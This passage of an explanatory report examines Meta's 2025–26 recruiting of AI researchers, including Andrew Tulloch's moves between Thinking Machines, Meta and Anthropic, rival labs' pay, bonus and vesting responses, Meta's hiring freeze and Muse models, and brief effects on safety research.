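The failure of all 13 approaches to Thinking Machines staff is also weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks. If each approach had a one in ten chance of producing a hire, the crude rate for OpenAI, there would be about a 25% chance that all 13 would fail. Unanimous refusal is even more likely if friends decide together. Tulloch's refusal of an exceptionally large offer is stronger evidence than an ignored message, but the Journal gave no terms for the other approaches.

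### Tulloch joins Meta, then leaves

On October 11, 2025, ten weeks after the article appeared, the Journal reported that Tulloch was leaving for Meta after all. Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Tulloch departs for Meta, WSJ reports* (2025) included the startup's confirmation that he had chosen a different path "for personal reasons".

His new terms are unknown. The Journal described his pay as undisclosed when it looked back on the hiring in September 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). CTech's *The $1.5 billion engineer* stated that he had reportedly received a package worth up to $1.5 billion, and The Next Web repeated this in April 2026, but that figure comes from the offer he turned down.

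If Meta raised its offer, Tulloch's August refusal was a step in a negotiation. If it offered the same or less, something else had changed, perhaps his view of the startup's prospects or his private circumstances. Jin and Hagey's article correctly reported that Tulloch and his colleagues said no that summer. Its explanation has held up less well, because "unwavering allegiance" poorly describes a choice that Tulloch, the article's main example, reversed within three months.

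Other colleagues followed, and by April 2026 five of the startup's founding members had gone to Meta, three had returned to OpenAI and one had joined Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Next Web. The article names only two of the five: Tulloch and Joshua Gross, an engineer who built Tinker, the startup's first product. Both had worked at Meta before, like the two recruits from Anthropic.

The three who went back to OpenAI in January 2026 were Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. The companies disagreed about how they left. The Information reported that Murati told staff she had fired Zoph, while Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, said that OpenAI had been talking to all three for weeks. Metz, another co-founder, stayed at OpenAI for only about seven months. In August 2026 he joined Meta, where he reports to Alexandr Wang (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). He is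 one of two Thinking Machines co-founders whom Meta hired after Zuckerberg failed to buy the company. Zoph went to Google that August.

Tulloch did not stay at Meta for long. Albergotti (2026) broke the news of his departure in Semafor's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* on September 9, 2026, a day after Meta launched its Muse agent. According to Albergotti's source, Tulloch had put off leaving until the launch, and his reasons were unclear. The Journal then reported that he was going to Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this when The Next Web published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*.

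Tulloch had spent about 11 months at Meta. Even if he had signed for the full $1.5 billion, spread evenly over six years, he would have earned roughly $230 million by then. Faster vesting in the first year would have raised that amount, but most of the $1.5 billion would still have depended on his staying.

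## How rivals responded and what Meta's hiring produced

Frontier labs were already paying their best researchers millions of dollars a year before Zuckerberg started calling them. In May 2025 Reuters, which had spoken to a dozen people involved in AI recruiting, reported that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year. Google DeepMind had offered some of its top researchers $20 million.

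The labs were also paying people to stay. When a few OpenAI researchers showed interest in joining Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI offered them retention bonuses of $2 million and at least $20 million in extra equity. Some had to stay only one more year to keep the whole bonus. Google DeepMind had shortened the vesting period of some stock packages from four years to three.

Zuckerberg was not the first billionaire to court researchers in person. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters that his 2023 job search had included lunch with Google co-founder Sergey Brin and a visit from an investor who came by private jet. OpenAI was not his best offer financially, but he chose it because it would commit people and computing power to the work he wanted to do.

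| Whose pay | Per year |
|---|---|
| Top engineers at large technology companies, on average | $0.54 million |
| Top OpenAI researchers | More than $10 million |
| Google DeepMind's top offers | $20 million |
| Meta, for a package of $100 million over four years | $25 million |
| Meta, for a package of $300 million over four years | $75 million |

Reuters reported the figures for the engineers, OpenAI and DeepMind. The Meta figures spread the reported packages evenly over four years. The $100 million package that drew attention in June 2025 is only a quarter more per year than DeepMind's best offers, while a $300 million package, a size Meta disputed, is almost four times those offers. So Meta joined a bidding war that was well under way and, if the largest reported figures are right, raised the top price several times over. The table probably understates the appeal of Meta's offers, because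 employees can sell vested Meta shares on the stock market, while OpenAI's shares are much harder to sell.

### Microsoft and Google

In July 2025 CNBC reported that Microsoft had hired about two dozen people from Google DeepMind in recent months (Jackson, 2025, *Microsoft Poaches Google's DeepMind AI Researchers for Copilot*). In early August the Journal described how Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who now ran Microsoft's AI division, had recruited them. Fudzilla's *Microsoft raids Deepmind for AI talent* (2025) put the number at 24 or more.

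Like Zuckerberg, Suleyman called candidates himself. He told them that his division worked like a startup, whereas DeepMind, with about 6,000 employees, had become slow. People who received his offers told the Journal that Microsoft paid much more than DeepMind but less than Meta, according to Oninvest's *Microsoft has begun poaching Google's AI talent, using Meta tactics*. Google replied that its staff turnover was below the industry average and that it hired from Microsoft too.

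Suleyman had started recruiting for Microsoft before Meta's campaign, although the resemblance between the two efforts made Microsoft look like an imitator. Dyos (2025), in *Microsoft's AI boss just raided Google*, reported in February 2025 that Suleyman had hired two of the scientists behind Google's tool for turning text into podcasts. Many of the people he called were former colleagues, so he had little need of Zuckerberg's example.

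Suleyman also refused to match Meta's pay. "I don't think anyone's matching those things," he said, as quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman says he won't match Meta's high-flying pay*. He thought Zuckerberg was hiring a lot of individuals rather than creating a team. Suleyman is a competitor, and his description doesn't fit the three researchers from OpenAI's Zurich office, who moved to Meta as a group.

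Google's biggest hiring deal that summer also had little to do with Meta. OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf, a startup that makes AI coding tools, for $3 billion. When the deal collapsed in July, Google paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive, Varun Mohan, along with a co-founder and a small group of staff, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Google took no stake in Windsurf, and had made the same kind of deal with Character.AI a year earlier.

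The Journal described a staff meeting attended by employees Google did not hire. Jacobs recounts that many came expecting to celebrate the sale to OpenAI, with a crew filming, but learned that Mohan was leaving, and some cried. The following Monday, Windsurf's new chief executive announced that Cognition, another AI startup, would buy the rest of the company and that every employee would share in the payout.

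Employees often join startups for the shares, which pay off if someone buys the company. They may be less willing to join if a founder can leave for a larger company before the sale. Fitch (2025) warned in *Big Tech is eating itself in talent war* that such deals could stifle the startups that large technology companies depend on. At Windsurf, Cognition's offer limited the damage, but the employees could not have known on Friday that it would come.

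### OpenAI's bonuses and stock

OpenAI's pay changes are easier to connect to Meta. In August 2025, after a summer of counteroffers, OpenAI gave some of its researchers and engineers one-time bonuses. Some received millions of dollars, according to HR Grapevine's (2025) summary of the Journal's reporting. The bonuses were very probably a response to Meta, because OpenAI had just lost at least ten people to it and Mark Chen had told staff that OpenAI was reviewing pay.

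In December, the Journal reported that OpenAI was ending its vesting cliff, the time new employees must wait before any of their stock vests. Technology companies usually set it at a year. This change is less closely connected to Meta's campaign. OpenAI had already cut the wait to six months in April 2025, before the campaign, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change in the summer.

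Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported that the stated purpose of ending the restriction was to let new employees take risks without fear of losing their jobs before they received any stock. Competition for recruits is a likely motive too, but the change does little to keep people, since someone who leaves after three months can now take some stock with them. Meta may have sped up a trend toward faster vesting but did not start it.

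At the end of December 2025 Berber Jin, Nate Rattner and Bradley Olson published The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. It used financial data that OpenAI had shown investors, which is firmer ground than the recollections of unnamed people. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee across a workforce of roughly 4,000:

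$1.5 million × 4,000 = $6 billion a year

OpenAI's stock pay was set to equal 46% of its revenue in 2025. The other large technology companies in the Journal's analysis averaged about 6% in the year before they went public. The Journal also put OpenAI's average stock pay per employee at more than seven times Google's in 2003, after inflation. That comparison is less certain, because NCEO's *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation* puts the inflation-adjusted multiple at about 4.5.

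The article linked the pressure on OpenAI's pay to Zuckerberg's offers and reported that more than 20 OpenAI employees had gone to Meta, at least double the number known in early August. But it did not show how much of the $6 billion resulted from those offers. OpenAI gave investors the data during the summer, when Meta's campaign was only a few months old, and the total probably includes stock promised earlier. The article also disclosed that the Journal's owner, News Corp, has a licensing deal with OpenAI.

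### The hiring freeze, departures and job cuts

In August 2025 Meta suddenly stopped hiring for its AI division. *Meta freezes AI hiring after blockbuster spending spree* (Bobrowsky, 2025) reported in the Journal that the freeze also barred employees from moving between teams in the division, and that outside hires needed Wang's permission. Bobrowsky's sources were unnamed, but a Meta spokesperson confirmed the freeze and called it "basic organizational planning".

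Some analysts were worried about the cost of Meta's stock pay, which made the hiring freeze look like a retreat. Meta's explanation is at least as plausible, because it had already hired more than 50 researchers and engineers, and Zuckerberg had wanted about 50. It also made exceptions for people it wanted badly enough, such as Tulloch, who joined in October.

A few recruits soon left, including Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, who returned to OpenAI after less than a month at Meta, Wired reported in late August. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the AI division, as Axios first reported, but spared TBD Lab, the group that included many of the expensive new researchers. The cuts came months after Meta had offered others $100 million, but they were consistent with Wang's argument, in a memo to Zuckerberg, for a small number of very good people.

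Meta later made similar changes across the company. In May 2026 it moved 7,000 employees into AI-related jobs just before a round of layoffs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026). Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September, 15% fewer than a year earlier.

Individual departures make news, so they are a poor guide to how well a lab keeps its staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies through public information, has compared arrivals with departures. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports its results for 2025:

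- Meta hired 3 people for each one who left.
- OpenAI hired 5.7.
- Anthropic hired 22.

These ratios partly reflect growth. Zeki found that Anthropic's research and engineering staff had been growing by about 152% a year and OpenAI's by 97%, and a company growing that fast will have many arrivals even if it loses staff at an ordinary rate. Still, Meta's result is weak for the company that was offering the most money. Meta did better at attracting people from DeepMind. Of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 21% went to Meta, compared with 14% to OpenAI and 25% to Anthropic.

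Current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Meta can't offer pre-IPO stock because it has been publicly traded since 2012.

### The Muse models

Meta Superintelligence Labs had released products by the autumn of 2026. In September the Journal wrote that Meta had released competitive models and a very cheap coding agent in recent months, according to a Chinese-language summary, *Meta 明星 AI 研究员安德鲁 · 塔洛克宣布离职* (杨, 2026). On September 8 Meta launched Muse in the United States. The agent can send emails, shop online and do other tasks for its user. It became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store and had 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, Witman reports.

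Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by October 21. That is quick growth, but Meta can advertise a new product to the 3.64 billion people who use its apps each day, and the figure does not measure how many account holders still use the agent.

Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full, followed on October 12. Meta (2026) called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in its quarterly results. On the Cheeky Pint podcast, Zuckerberg said that Meta trains its models to be good personal agents and puts particular effort into their understanding of images and video.

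In May 2025 Meta was struggling to finish Behemoth. Less than 16 months after Zuckerberg announced the new lab, the lab had a successful agent and a model that Meta was willing to compare with the best. Meta had been spending tens of billions of dollars on AI before it hired the new team, so money for chips alone had not been enough.

On the other hand, Meta had set out to build superintelligence, and after more than a year it was announcing its first frontier model, long after its main competitors had announced theirs. Anthropic had lost very few people to Meta and was attracting many from elsewhere. Tulloch, the recruit Zuckerberg had pursued hardest, had already left. The old team might also have recovered from Llama 4 with another year and a much larger budget, as teams sometimes do after a bad release. The results suggest that the hiring helped Meta compete again, but not that it put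 Meta in the lead.

### Researchers and computers

Meta's capital spending rose at the same time, which makes the effect of the hiring hard to isolate. In October 2026 the company raised the bottom of its forecast for the year to $135 billion and kept the top at $145 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*. At the middle of that range, the increase over 2025 is:

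$140 billion − $72.2 billion = $67.8 billion

This is about 18 times the $3.75 billion upper bound for a year of the new team's pay. Meta's free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and capital spending, was minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $10.6 billion a year earlier.

Meta's computing power had helped it recruit the new team, and the team's work then helped persuade Zuckerberg to buy more. He said on the podcast that Meta's leaders were excited by the progress at the end of 2025 and decided, before seeing the finished models, to spend $100 billion or $200 billion, a figure he gave off the cuff. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, repeatedly warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

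The researchers may deserve part of the credit. Gerut cites an S&P Global estimate that spending on technology infrastructure would rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026. Meta's spending was growing at almost the same rate, so Meta was only keeping pace with the industry. The comparison is loose because cloud companies build many of the data centers for other labs to rent.

*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that very high salaries are rational for companies with such large hardware budgets. The upper bound on the team's pay, $3.75 billion, is 2.7% of the $140 billion hardware budget, so the team would pay for itself if it made Meta's computers about 3% more useful. But this calculation compares hiring the team with hiring nobody. Meta could have hired other capable researchers for a fraction of the price, so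 the extra money was worth spending only if the stars were sufficiently better.

### Effects on safety work

The reporting on Meta's campaign mostly covers how many researchers moved and what they earned, and it gives little basis for judging whether safety research lost staff or money. Meta mainly wanted people who could make models more capable. Zuckerberg's memo of June 30, 2025 described the past work of 11 recruits and didn't mention safety research for any of them. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta, but he was Safe Superintelligence's chief executive and went alone.

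Competition between labs may also affect safety by leading them to publish less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind was holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months to keep competitors from benefiting. According to Nolan, the new rules made it harder to publish research that might expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products, which outsiders need to judge how safe those products are. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. It introduced the rules before Meta's campaign began, so they resulted from the wider competition.

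A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, the day before Tulloch told colleagues he was leaving Meta. The Journal reported that the researcher feared Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build technology they might be unable to control.
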